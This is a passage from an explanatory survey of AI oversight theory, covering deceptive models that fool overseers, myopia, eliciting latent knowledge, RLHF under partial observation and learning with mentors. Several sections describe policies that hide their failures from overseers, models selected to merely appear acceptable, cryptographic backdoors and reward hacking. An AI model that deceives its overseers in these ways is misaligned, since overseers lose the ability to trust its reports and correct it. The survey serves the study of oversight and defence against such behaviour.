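The argument also assumes that the route training takes affects the final model. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* contrasts a world in which early interventions can strongly shape the final model with one in which training reaches much the same result regardless. Training doesn't penalize a deceptive model that completely fools the overseer. If training ends at the best-scoring model whatever route it takes, and that model is deceptive, early interventions won't prevent that outcome.

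### Predicates that are safe but useless

An acceptability predicate is easy to find if the model doesn't have to be useful. "The model always outputs nothing" rules out deception, and an overseer can make sure it holds by replacing the model with a program that outputs nothing. "The model is exactly this program, which I wrote by hand" is just as easy to check, but anyone who can write the program doesn't need machine learning.

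Hubinger excludes such predicates with two *competitiveness* conditions. *Performance competitiveness* requires that the best model in the effective region not be much worse than the best non-catastrophic model of any kind. This conflicts with the buffer condition, because a wider buffer zone gives more warning but discards more safe models, perhaps including the best ones. *Training competitiveness* requires that the inspections not make training too much harder. If an inspection uses as many resources as 100 training steps and the overseer needs one every ten steps, training uses 11 times the resources it would without inspections.

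### Myopia

Hubinger's main candidate for the predicate was *myopia*. *Open Problems in Myopia*, which he co-wrote, calls an agent *time-limited myopic* if it gives no weight to future rewards. Suppose an agent can give up one point of reward now, by behaving well, to gain ten points ten steps later. An agent that values reward 10% less with each step of delay values the gain at 10 × 0.9^10, or about 3.5 points, so giving up the point is worthwhile. A myopic agent values the gain at zero, so it has no reason to behave well in training for the sake of what it could do after deployment.

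A myopic agent still needs a present goal, and one suggestion is to have it imitate a person. Such an agent would never imitate the person badly today to make imitation easier tomorrow. *Open Problems in Myopia* concedes that the safety argument covers only perfect imitation. Hubinger used a more capable target, *HCH*, an imagined person who can pass questions to copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The model would return whatever action it predicts HCH would take.

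It is unclear what an overseer would have to look for. In a discussion of *a positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic ai*, one participant objected that it makes no difference whether the work comes from something that internally resembles a myopic HCH, since a computer's transistors contain no models of the future either. The reply was that nothing inside the model would look like HCH, because some powerful optimisation process would do the work. An overseer would then have to find that process and work out what it optimises for, which is much harder than reading off a discount rate. Imitation also raises a problem for the claim that A implies S. People plan ahead and sometimes deceive, so a myopic model could still copy the actions of someone who cares about the future.

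Hubinger stopped work on this agenda, and it appeared unfinished in 2022 with a note that his views had since shifted. A commenter on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* who had discussed it with him reported that one change was a preference for inspecting a property such as myopia directly, without pseudo-inputs. The overseer then doesn't have to predict the inputs a model will meet, but the guarantee depends on the choice of property. The induction is valid, but nobody appears to have shown that myopia, or any other property, meets all its conditions for a large neural network.

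### Training against the overseer's verdict

Developers can't train on the predicate A itself, only on the overseer's opinion of whether a model satisfies it. Another commenter on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* objected that this could make matters worse, because training would select models that appear to satisfy A. Some would satisfy it, but others would be as bad as before and harder to detect.

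Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the predicate has to work only before a model becomes deceptive. Until then, the danger is only that training will overfit to the overseer's mistakes, as it can to any imperfect measure. He thought this could be solved if the property was easy to verify.

The reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Training that tries many harmless but unacceptable variants will probably get one approved by mistake, like the developer who submits 20 bad versions to a random test. The oversight condition excludes models that are harmless, unacceptable and approved, so this one leaves a gap in the buffer zone even though no model has deceived anyone. An overseer who is accurate on models picked at random may therefore be far too inaccurate on models that training has selected for approval.

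### Rice's theorem

Hubinger gave Rice's theorem, a 1950s result in the theory of computation, as one reason for not checking for deceptive behaviour directly. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

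Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program ever prints "attack". For any program P and input w, we could write a new program that runs P on w without printing anything, and then prints "attack". The new program prints "attack" if and only if P stops on w. The algorithm could therefore tell whether any program stops on any input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The general proof works the same way.

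Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but an overseer has only one model, or one family of models, to check. A phone whose decision depends on 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible contexts. A computer that checks a million contexts a second can get through them all in 18 minutes and establish with certainty whether the phone ever silences the hospital. The same applies in principle to any network with a limited input, finite precision and a fixed number of steps, because it has finitely many possible inputs and always stops. A language model that accepts 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs of that length. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking them all, but there isn't enough time to do it.

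An overseer may also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Such a checker can still be useful if it never approves a dangerous model and developers can build good models that it approves. An acceptability predicate can also concern a model's internal structure, in which case Rice's theorem may not apply. Someone would then have to prove that the structure rules out the dangerous behaviour. For large networks, the serious obstacles are the amount of computation the check requires and the difficulty of understanding the model's internals.

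### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the much stronger claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. The paper is a single-author preprint, and a computer check of its core theorems was still in progress when it appeared. Its five "pillars" cover geometry, computation, statistics, information and training. The results on computation are the most solid, but several others rest on doubtful assumptions.

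By Yao's Theorem 5.3, deciding whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete. One bad input proves a policy unsafe, but nobody knows a method that can prove safety quickly for every safe policy. With 60 yes-or-no facts instead of 30, the exhaustive check of the phone would take about 36,500 years. The theorem doesn't make every policy hard to check, so developers can look for models that are easy to check. Problems in coNP lie within PSPACE, so in principle a sufficiently powerful prover could convince a weak overseer that a policy is safe.

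Yao extends this result to error tolerances above zero, but only those smaller than the lowest non-zero error rate a policy can have, which don't permit a single error. Random testing becomes possible with larger tolerances, but the one-in-a-billion tolerance that Yao thinks society will demand would require about three billion tests for δ = 0.05, which is a serious practical difficulty but a different one from coNP-completeness.

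The geometric argument is weaker. Theorem 5.1 says that the robustly safe policies of a common type of neural network have *measure zero*, so randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of producing one. Yao's proof sketch argues that a small change to the weights can always make a safe policy unsafe, so the safe set has no interior "and thus has measure zero". But a set with no interior can have positive measure. The irrational numbers between 0 and 1 have no interior, yet a random number in that range is irrational with probability 1. The premise is doubtful too. If a phone is safe at any volume up to 5, a phone set to 3 remains safe after a small change. In Yao's simulation of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) fell below the chosen hazard threshold. Linear policies are simpler than neural networks, and the threshold allows some hazard, so the simulation doesn't refute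 the theorem. But it can't support a claim of measure zero either, although Yao says it does.

Theorem 5.9 gives the fraction of safe policies as 2^(−2^m) for m yes-or-no facts, assuming that only one policy is safe. Two facts produce four contexts and 16 policies, so one policy in 16 would be safe. If silencing the hospital is the only dangerous act and matters in just one of the four contexts, eight of the 16 are safe. The fraction depends on how many contexts have a forbidden answer, and developers don't pick policies at random anyway.

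Yao also argues that a learner needs comprehensive examples of a safety rule, which only someone who already knew the whole rule could supply. But PAC learners generalise from a sample. Yao's worry is still justified for rare disasters, which the sample may not contain. Christiano's pseudo-inputs are an attempt to deal with this, since an adversary can use them to describe a disaster nobody has yet seen.

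A policy with a cryptographic backdoor is the hardest of Yao's constructions for an overseer to deal with. Its catastrophic behaviour depends on a secret key, and checking that the policy is safe is as hard as breaking the cryptography, so neither inspection nor testing works. Hubinger's approach requires only that training never reach such a policy, not that an overseer be able to recognise it. One of Yao's proposals is likewise to restrict AI systems to a level at which verification remains feasible.

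### Finding out what a model knows

An overseer could skip most of this if the model's own answers about itself and the world were reliable. The difficulty is getting the model to report what it has learned rather than what people will believe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, described this problem in a 2021 report and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*.

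In ARC's example, an AI system operates the machinery that guards a diamond in a vault. The system has learned to predict what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal state may register the theft, because the theft affects other things it predicts, but the person watching the screen still sees a diamond. ARC asks how to train a *reporter*, an addition to the system that uses what the system has learned to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

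The obvious method is to train the reporter on questions that people have answered. Suppose they answer 10,000 questions and get 100 wrong. A reporter that translates the system's knowledge correctly will match 99% of their answers, while one that predicts what a person would say will match all of them, so training favours the second. If the developer removes the 100 mistakes, both match every answer. The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training then gives the system no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner thinks is true. The user whose spouse called from overseas had the same problem, because two rules fitted every recorded call, but here the two reporters differ exactly where the overseer can't tell which one is right.

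ARC considered favouring simple reporters, or ones that compute their answers quickly. But if the system's concepts differ greatly from human ones, translating them could be more complicated and slower than imitating a person. ARC wanted a method that would work even in that case. It held a contest in early 2022 and awarded $274,000 in prizes for promising ideas, none of which solved the problem.

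ARC's researchers then turned to explaining mathematically why a network produces its outputs. Given an explanation of why the camera normally shows a diamond, an overseer could flag cases where it shows one for a different reason, even without knowing that reason. By late 2025, ARC had concentrated on the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights more accurately than random sampling could with the same amount of computation. No general method for eliciting latent knowledge appears to have been published by October 2026, so an overseer who asks a model whether the diamond is safe still has no proof that the answer reflects what the model has learned.

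## What must be assumed about the overseer and the environment

Every guarantee so far depends on an assumption about the overseer. A coach's rules must stay fixed, and the judge of a debate must almost never misjudge the last step. RLHF requires that the overseer be able to see what the model did, but often people can't. A chatbot may draw on web pages that its user never opens, and a coding agent may run hundreds of commands while its user reads only a log.

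### Rewarding what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from an overseer who sees only part of what happens. The overseer sees an observation, such as a log, and assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced it. They then judge the observation by the average *return* (total reward) of those courses of events, weighted by those probabilities.

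Standard RLHF treats these judgements as if the overseer had seen the events themselves. Even with unlimited comparisons, it recovers only the *apparent return*, which is how good the events look to someone who sees the log. It then trains the policy to maximize that return.

Suppose that under policy A, a phone lists every call it silences, including its mistakes. A typical week is worth 5 to the user and appears to be worth 5. Under policy B, the phone leaves its mistakes off the list, so a typical week is worth 3 but appears to be worth 6. By the usual formula for comparisons, a user who saw everything would prefer B's week only 12% of the time, but a user who sees only the lists prefers it 73% of the time. RLHF therefore chooses B, and collecting more comparisons makes the wrong ranking more certain.

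Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong like this. A policy's *overestimation error* is the average amount by which events look better than they are, counting zero when they don't, and its *underestimation error* is the average amount by which they look worse. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another policy if its overestimation error and its apparent return are both higher. B shows deceptive inflation relative to A because its overestimation error is 3, compared with 0 for A, and its apparent return is 6, compared with 5.

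A policy shows *overjustification* relative to another policy if both its underestimation error and its true return are lower. Suppose a phone works quietly and is worth 5, but its sceptical user thinks it is worth 2. Another phone interrupts the user with a full account of every call. The interruptions reduce its worth to 3, which the user estimates correctly. RLHF selects the second phone because the user rates it higher.

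Theorem 4.5 assumes that a given state of the world always produces the same observation. Under that assumption, if one policy is the best but doesn't look the best, and another looks the best but isn't, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both relative to the best one. This follows because apparent return equals true return plus overestimation error minus underestimation error. The best-looking policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best one, so its overestimation error must be higher or its underestimation error lower.

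"Deceptive" doesn't imply intention here, since the definition refers only to errors in the overseer's estimates. The theorem doesn't show how much true return the user loses, and it doesn't apply if the best policy also looks best. It extends to direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Which training failure occurs depends on how much the overseer trusts a log without error messages. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose the user rates a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and a skipped installation at 0. If the user assigns probability p to a hidden failure when the log contains no message, they rate that log at −6p. Hiding a failure therefore earns a better rating than showing it when p is below 5/6. In another example, a user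 who is too suspicious of short logs trains the agent to produce a long log that the user doesn't want to read.

### Correcting for what the overseer believes

A developer who knows what the overseer believed can apply each judgement to the events the overseer had in mind, instead of the events that took place. In Theorem 5.2, Lang and colleagues show that even if the developer knows these beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons, the feedback determines the return function only up to a harmless added constant and an *ambiguity* that may be harmful.

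The ambiguity is the set ker B ∩ im Γ. The matrix B encodes the overseer's beliefs and maps the returns of events to the apparent returns of observations. Its kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under all of those beliefs. The set im Γ contains the return functions that are sums of rewards for individual states. A change in both sets leaves every comparison unchanged.

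For example, suppose an empty log has two possible explanations that the user considers equally likely. Either the phone correctly silenced a call, which the user values at 4, or it silenced one by mistake, which the user values at −2. The user rates the log at the average, 1, and would give the same rating if the two values were swapped. If no other observation distinguishes the original values from the swapped ones, no algorithm can tell from the feedback whether this user likes or hates missing important calls, and a policy trained on the wrong values would select important calls to silence.

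In simulations of four settings in which standard RLHF failed, a version that accounted for the overseer's beliefs found the best policy in three. Ambiguity explains the failure in the fourth. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successful settings, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

It is hard to know someone's beliefs exactly, but by Theorem 5.4, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns if there is no ambiguity. The size of the errors in the returns depends on how close the case is to being ambiguous. For example, suppose two courses of events differ in value by 4. The overseer thinks the better one has a probability of 50% after one observation and 60% after another, so the ratings of the two observations differ by 0.4. A developer who mistakenly assumes 55% instead of 60% will infer a difference in value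 of 8 instead of 4.

People also don't have a probability in mind for every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that an overseer thinks in terms of features. The overseer believes that each feature is present to some degree, gives it a weight, and rates what they see by adding up the weighted features. In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4 give four equations, which can be solved for the four unknown weights. She dislikes rule-breaking (−2) and moral lessons (−1) but likes non-linear storytelling (2) and scariness (1).

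By their Theorem 2.11, the developer can recover the true return if the features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of the features the overseer believed were present in the observations. Prior knowledge can make up for missing observations. For example, if the developer knows that children's weights for scariness and moral lessons are always exact opposites, three of Alice's stories are enough.

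The condition fails if the overseer never notices some feature. Suppose a reviewer rates pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. If the reviewer spots no vulnerabilities in the other pieces either, the ratings don't determine the weight of vulnerabilities and are even compatible with rewarding them. Lang and Forré show that adding one example in which the reviewer does spot a vulnerability can solve the problem. If the reviewer rates working code 1 and working code with a visible vulnerability −4, the weight of a vulnerability is −5, and the developer can correct the rating of the code with the missed vulnerability from 1 to −4.

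To make this correction, however, the developer has to know that the code contains a vulnerability the reviewer missed. An overseer lacks this kind of knowledge when a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The method turns a mistaken judgement into a useful one only if something other than the overseer supplies an account of what really happened.

Lang and Forré relax the requirement for an exact model of the overseer's beliefs. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and feedback that the other can. Theorem 3.2 shows that a developer who doesn't know the correct model can still recover the true return by using a model that covers it and leaves no ambiguity. A model with more features is more likely to cover the correct one, but it also has more weights to determine, so its ambiguity may be larger. As an idea for future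 experiments, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from inside a large neural network. The theorem doesn't establish whether such features cover a person's beliefs.

### Misjudging what the agent can do

An overseer who sees everything may still misjudge what the agent will be able to do after training. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car with two routes, a shorter one along the edge of a cliff and a longer one well away from it. An overseer who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car learns from that preference but drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

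For Dandekar and colleagues, the ideal belief is one that leads the overseer to give the most useful preferences, meaning those from which training produces the best policy it can. They define the *agent-labeler disagreement* δ as the difference between the value that an action has under the ideal belief and the value that the overseer thinks it has. Their Theorem 4.3 states that a disagreement about one action in one state lowers the expected return by at most

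δ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a disagreement of 0.5 could cost up to 50. The theorem also assumes that the overseer compares single steps without random error, and that the policy is a simple table of actions that obeys every preference. A corollary covers several disagreements by using the largest.

The proof has a gap because it treats the ideal belief as an accurate forecast of how well the trained agent will do, whereas the definition requires only that the belief lead to the best preferences. Suppose γ is 0.9, the safe road is worth 0, and the risky road leads to a junction where the car can win or lose 10. The overseer has no say over what the car does at the junction, and after training it always loses. An overseer who thinks the car will lose 50.1% of the time values the risky road at −0.018 and correctly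 prefers the safe one, so this belief counts as ideal. An overseer who thinks the car will lose 49.9% of the time values the risky road at +0.018 and prefers it. The disagreement is 0.036, so the theorem limits the loss to 0.36, but the actual loss is 9. The bound holds in this example if one measures the disagreement against an accurate forecast.

Dandekar and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a grid with cliffs. Each agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and the simulated overseer based its preferences on an assumed share, which could be wrong. For agents that moved at random 50% of the time, preferences based on the correct share led to an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 for preferences that assumed no random moves. But for agents that moved at random 10% of the time, assuming no random moves worked better than assuming the correct share (3.11 against 1.47),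 so an accurate belief is not always the most useful one. In a separate study, people who had seen a car crashing favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen it driving well, so overseers' beliefs about an agent seem to affect their preferences.

### Errors that more feedback can't remove

If feedback has a consistent flaw, a model may keep making mistakes no matter how much feedback it gets. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, claims that this is true of all learning dominated by human supervision. By the preprint's main theorem, the learner's error, measured against the true task, exceeds the best available model's error by at least a fixed amount. This *error floor* doesn't fall with more data or a larger model.

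The theorem makes three assumptions. First, all information about the right answer reaches the learner through human feedback. Second, training eventually finds a model that fits this feedback as well as possible. Third, every model that fits the feedback best is worse at the true task, by some positive amount, than the best available model. The third assumption already contains the conclusion. The theorem shows that perfect training on misleading feedback produces a model worse at the true task than the best available one, but it does not show that human feedback is misleading.

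The preprint then derives floors on the error rate in six mathematical frameworks. The most convincing argument concerns cases in which people give the same feedback whichever of two answers is right. Suppose a phone should ring for 70% of calls of some type and stay silent for the other 30%, but neither the call's data nor the user's feedback shows which calls are which. The phone can do no better than ring for all of them, so it will be wrong about 30% of them even after the user has judged a million calls.

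Other parts of the argument don't hold up as well. Rodriguez Dominguez counts random noise in people's labels as one source of the floor, but this error disappears with enough data. If a user gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time, the majority of many verdicts on the same case will be right. In Theorem 7, Rodriguez Dominguez claims that optimising a biased measure of usefulness must lead to a worse policy whenever the bias varies between policies. But if the bias equals each policy's true usefulness, the biased measure is twice the true one, and the same policy is best under both.

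The preprint is more useful on what would remove a floor. An *auxiliary channel* is any source of information other than human feedback, such as running a program to see whether it works. It helps only if it provides information about the right answer that the feedback doesn't contain, and it removes the floor completely if it settles everything the feedback leaves open. If feedback leaves two answers equally likely, one bit of information is missing. A test that is right 89% of the time supplies about half a bit, and a learner that relies on it will still be wrong 11% of the time. A second model that has learned only from the same human feedback can average out random errors but adds no new information.

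The preprint's experiments provide little evidence about whether human feedback has such a floor in practice. In one, a score based on human feedback picked the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem 69.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 100% when the choice depended entirely on the auxiliary channel, but that channel was the answer key. On programming problems, combining a test of correctness with the human score gave no improvement (48.1% both ways), which Rodriguez Dominguez attributes to how the scores were rescaled. On real human preferences, the models trained on human feedback alone agreed with people on fewer than half of the pairs. Guessing would achieve 50%, so these results point to a fault in the training or scoring rather than a limit on what people can teach.

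### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The guarantees about learning also assume an environment in which the learner can recover from its mistakes. A phone that silences the wrong call can learn from the user's complaint, but a car can't recover from driving off a cliff. Theorists call a situation a *trap* if one wrong action can cause a loss that the agent can never undo. An agent that tries every action will fall into traps, while one that avoids every unfamiliar action may never do anything useful.

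The essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes letting an agent hand any decision to an advisor. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the environment and what is valuable, one of which must be true. Roughly, it acts alone when it expects its own choice to lose little value under the hypotheses it still considers plausible. Otherwise it lets the advisor act and learns from what the advisor does. The main theorem is that, if the agent plans over a long enough period, it gets almost all the value it could have got by knowing the truth from the start.

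According to a comment on the essay, an agent that plans t steps ahead delegates to the advisor on the order of t^(2/3) times. Leaving aside constants, that is 10,000 times in a million steps, or 1%. To keep the losses from delegating from adding up, the advisor's average loss per decision, as a share of everything the agent could achieve, must shrink faster than 1/t^(2/3). An ordinary mistake that spoils one of the million steps is no problem. But if a trap would wipe out everything the agent could achieve, the advisor's chance of walking into one must be well below 1 in 10,000 per decision.

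The advisor must also know the environment. Suppose an action is a trap in one possible world and essential for success in another, and the agent can't tell the two worlds apart beforehand. No agent can guarantee a good result in both, so the advisor has to know which world the agent is in. For an advisor who has only beliefs about the environment, the essay proves only that the agent will eventually do about as well as those beliefs allow, provided the agent's prior treats them as well calibrated. The agent can still fall into a trap that the advisor has never imagined.

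The theorem even allows for events that make the advisor unreliable, such as the agent manipulating the advisor or somebody tampering with the channel between them. But such events must be avoidable for a long time with little loss, and the advisor must avoid them as though the agent would afterwards do the worst possible thing. The essay concedes that this second requirement is much too strong.

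Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a related problem, in which each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has to maximise the product of these chances. It can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can avoid both if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an ordinary learner could learn when mistakes are harmless. As the number of rounds grows, both the share of rounds in which the agent asks and the gap between its safety and the mentor's then fall to zero.

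*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) requires that the agent's total risk beyond its mentor's, not just the average per round, approach zero as the period gets longer. A low average is not enough, because even a risk of 1 in 1,000 per round leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely. An agent with a reckless mentor may therefore meet the requirement and still be reckless.

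These results also assume that help arrives before the agent has to act. A phone can let a call ring while it waits for its user's answer, but a car approaching a junction at speed may have no time to ask and no safe way to wait. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain safely, for a reward of zero. If every new case is far from all the familiar ones, the agent has no safe way to find out when acting would be worthwhile, so it can't make its average loss, compared with the best policy, shrink towards zero.

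### Reaching agreement

The settings so far have had one overseer, whose wishes the agent tries to discover. When many people must agree on many things, communication can become an obstacle. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much N agents, including people and AI systems, must communicate to agree on M objectives.

An objective gives each possible state of a task a value between 0 and 1. Each agent has its own information about the state and its own *prior*, its beliefs before receiving any information. The agents exchange messages, update their beliefs, and compute an expected value for each objective. They have reached ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement if, for every objective, the expected values of any two agents differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

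If the agents share a prior, they can agree with fairly little communication. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Nayebi cites Scott Aaronson's result that two such agents need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of how many states the task has. With ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages. But Nayebi considers a shared prior unlikely even between two people, let alone between an AI system and everyone who uses it, and drops the assumption.

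The general lower bound says that in some cases any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M·N²·log(1/ε)

bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that it is intractable to encode "all human values" and that people should agree on a short list. The bound gives only limited support to this. With 100 objectives, ten agents and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, before an unspecified constant. Doubling the number of objectives merely doubles it. The cost becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomically large, and then only if every one of them needs its own discussion. A random test of 60 requirements avoids this cost, whatever the length of the full list, by accepting that the model may violate a few.

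The number of possible states, D, may matter more. For a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first construct a shared prior in a particular way and no single message changes their beliefs too sharply, the bound rises to

M·N²·(Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the priors are. Suppose a user thinks that 1% of calls are urgent and the phone starts out at 6%. Adding the differences for urgent and other calls gives ν = 0.1. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a call, D is about a billion, and the two need some 430 million bits to agree on one objective in the worst case. Nayebi's own method for reaching agreement also takes a number of messages that grows in proportion to D.

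Agents with limited computing power do much worse. In Nayebi's example, two agents with a shared prior and very generous tolerances might need a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. But this is an upper limit for one method, so agreement might be possible in fewer steps. The method also requires the agents' conversation to be at least loosely similar, statistically, to one between perfect reasoners.

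A more practical result is that if agents learn about each other's priors by random sampling, and the priors differ by only one part in a million, they need on the order of a million samples before they start talking. Nayebi concludes from results like this that *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well by exploiting flaws in its reward, is "globally inevitable". The proof shows that random sampling can miss rare disagreements, but not that any system will exploit them. Nayebi's advice to concentrate on the cases that matter most for safety is sound whether or not reward hacking is inevitable.

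The framework assumes that agents report their expectations honestly and update them by the rules of probability. It also counts agreement as success, even when a user and a phone agree only because both rely on the mistaken spam label for the hospital's number.

### What each assumption prevents

| Assumption | What can fail without it |
|---|---|
| The overseer sees everything that matters. | RLHF rewards policies that hide their failures or waste effort on looking good. |
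| The developer knows what the overseer believes about the unseen parts. | The developer credits the overseer's judgements to the wrong events. |
| The overseer's beliefs, taken together, separate good outcomes from bad ones. | Opposite preferences fit the same feedback, however much of it there is. |
| The overseer judges the agent's abilities correctly. | The overseer may prefer behaviour that the trained agent can't carry out safely. |
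| Feedback or some other source shows which answer is right. | Some errors remain even with unlimited data and perfect training. |
| The agent can recover from its mistakes. | Learning by trial and error ends in a trap. |
| The advisor knows where the traps are. | The agent is only as safe as the advisor's beliefs allow. |
| The mentor's behaviour is learnable. | The agent must keep asking for help or face almost certain catastrophe. |
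| Help arrives in time, or waiting is safe. | The agent has to act without the advice that its guarantee depends on. |
| People and AI systems start from similar beliefs. | In the worst case, the communication needed for agreement can grow with the number of possible states. |

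## Experiments with simulated overseers

A researcher can't see a person's rules, so a trial with people can't easily show whether a model has learned them. If a program plays the overseer, the researcher knows the right answer to every case. They can make a theorem's assumptions true and check that its conclusion holds, then break an assumption a little at a time and measure how quickly the results get worse. These experiments can't show whether people satisfy the assumptions.

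### Algorithms as coaches

Markos and colleagues tested machine coaching with algorithms they call *proxy coaches* instead of people, for three reasons. Few people are fluent in the formal logic of the protocol, and no program translates everyday language into that logic reliably enough. People can't write down their own policy, so a bad result could come from the theory, the rule language or the coach. They also tire in long sessions, adapt to the experiment without noticing, and may suppress their natural reactions when coaching from someone else's rules.

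The trials used a simplified form of coaching in which every rule gives a yes or no answer to the same question and no rule uses another rule's conclusion. Suppose the question is whether an animal can fly, and the learner's only rule is that birds fly. It meets an animal that is a bird and a penguin, predicts that it flies, and gives its rule as the reason. The coach replies that penguins do not fly. The learner adds this rule and ranks it above the old one, so it gets the next penguin right and still predicts that a sparrow can fly. It will continue to predict that ostriches fly until it meets one and the coach corrects it.

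Markos and colleagues generated 132 hidden policies, each a ranked list of rules about 20 yes-or-no facts. For each policy they drew 1,000 of the roughly one million possible cases and dropped those on which the policy had no answer. They gave the coach 70% of the rest, labelled with the policy's answers, and kept 30% for the final test. The coach never saw the policy itself. Coaching then ran through 500 further cases. There were four coaches:

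- The *full-path* coach trained a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When the learner's answer differed from the tree's, the coach returned every step on the tree's path as a condition, such as "an adult bird that is a penguin does not fly".
- The *short-path* coach used the same kind of tree but cut the path as early as it could, provided that the advice was still more specific than the learner's own rule and gave the tree's answer. It might say "a bird that is a penguin does not fly".
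- The *forest* coach trained 20 trees, each on a random tenth of the examples, and took a vote. From the trees that agreed with the result, it chose the path that applied to the fewest examples.
- The *evolutionary* coach had no tree. It started with a rule that described the current case in full, tried dropping conditions one at a time, tested each version on a copy of the learner, and favoured the versions that helped most on its labelled examples.

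The table gives the average results on the test cases, with accuracy calculated from the other columns.

| Coach | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy when the learner answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full path | 93% | 3% | 4% | 97% |
| Short path | 93% | 6% | 1% | 94% |
| Forest | 84% | 13% | 3% | 87% |
| Evolutionary | 80% | 19% | 1% | 81% |

The paper reports 0% wrong for the full-path coach, but this must be a mistake, because the row would then add up to only 97% and half of the policies had at least 2% wrong.

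About 10 to 20 pieces of advice were enough for fairly good performance. The longest runs used roughly 70 pieces from the full-path coach, 40 from the short-path coach, 140 from the forest coach and 60 from the evolutionary coach. With the full-path and short-path tree coaches, the learner finished with fewer rules than the hidden policy had. With the forest and evolutionary coaches, which chose their advice without looking at the learner's explanations, it finished with more rules and kept making mistakes. The evolutionary coach's learner was right on 94% of the examples the coach had used to test its advice but only 80% of new cases, which means that much of the advice fitted the examples rather than the policy.

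Markos and colleagues also compared the learner with its coach. Both the coach's answers and the correct ones were known, so they could measure how often the learner agreed with its coach but was wrong. On the test cases, the full-path learner gave no answer 4% of the time but never contradicted its tree, so the 3% of cases it got wrong were mistakes copied from the tree.

These trials check only part of Michael's theorem. The tree coaches corrected the learner when its answer was wrong, not when its reasons were, so the trials don't test the stronger guarantee about explanations. Coaching ran through a fixed set of cases instead of stopping after a long run without corrections, so ε and δ are also untested. Two paths through one tree never apply to the same case, so the full-path coach's rules can't conflict and their ranking doesn't matter. Its success therefore doesn't show whether a coach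 with conflicting rules would have to repeat the same corrections many times, a question the proof sketch leaves open.

### Feedback with mistakes in it

The tree coaches made mistakes because they had learned imperfectly, whereas Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, put false answers into the feedback on purpose. Their learner starts with a large space of candidate reward functions. The overseer compares two stretches of a robot's movement, and the learner discards every candidate that ranks them the other way. It asks only about pairs on which the remaining candidates disagree, so each answer rules out some of them.

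If every answer is true and some candidate matches the overseer exactly, the learner meets the PAC guarantee with tolerances ε and δ after a number of comparisons on the order of

ζ·(d·log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ))·log(1/ε).

Here d is the VC dimension of the reward model, and ζ is larger when candidates that are nearly right still disagree about many pairs. The number of comparisons grows roughly with log(1/ε), whereas the number of training calls for the phone grew with 1/ε. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.05% would take about two and a half times as many comparisons, but 100 times as many calls for the phone.

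With this method, a single false answer permanently removes the true reward function. Xie and colleagues therefore collect answers in batches of N and choose a *conservativeness level* γ, the largest share of false answers they expect in any batch. They keep a candidate reward function if it agrees with at least (1 − γ)N of the answers, rounded down. With ten answers and γ = 0.2, a candidate can disagree with up to two. They prove that the true reward function is never removed as long as no batch contains more false answers than γ allows.

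The experiments tested the method on simulated robots. A program ranked the movements by a known reward function and flipped a set share of its answers in each batch. The baseline fitted its reward model with the usual formula for comparisons. The table shows the average reward over five runs as a percentage of what the robot earned when it planned with the true reward function.

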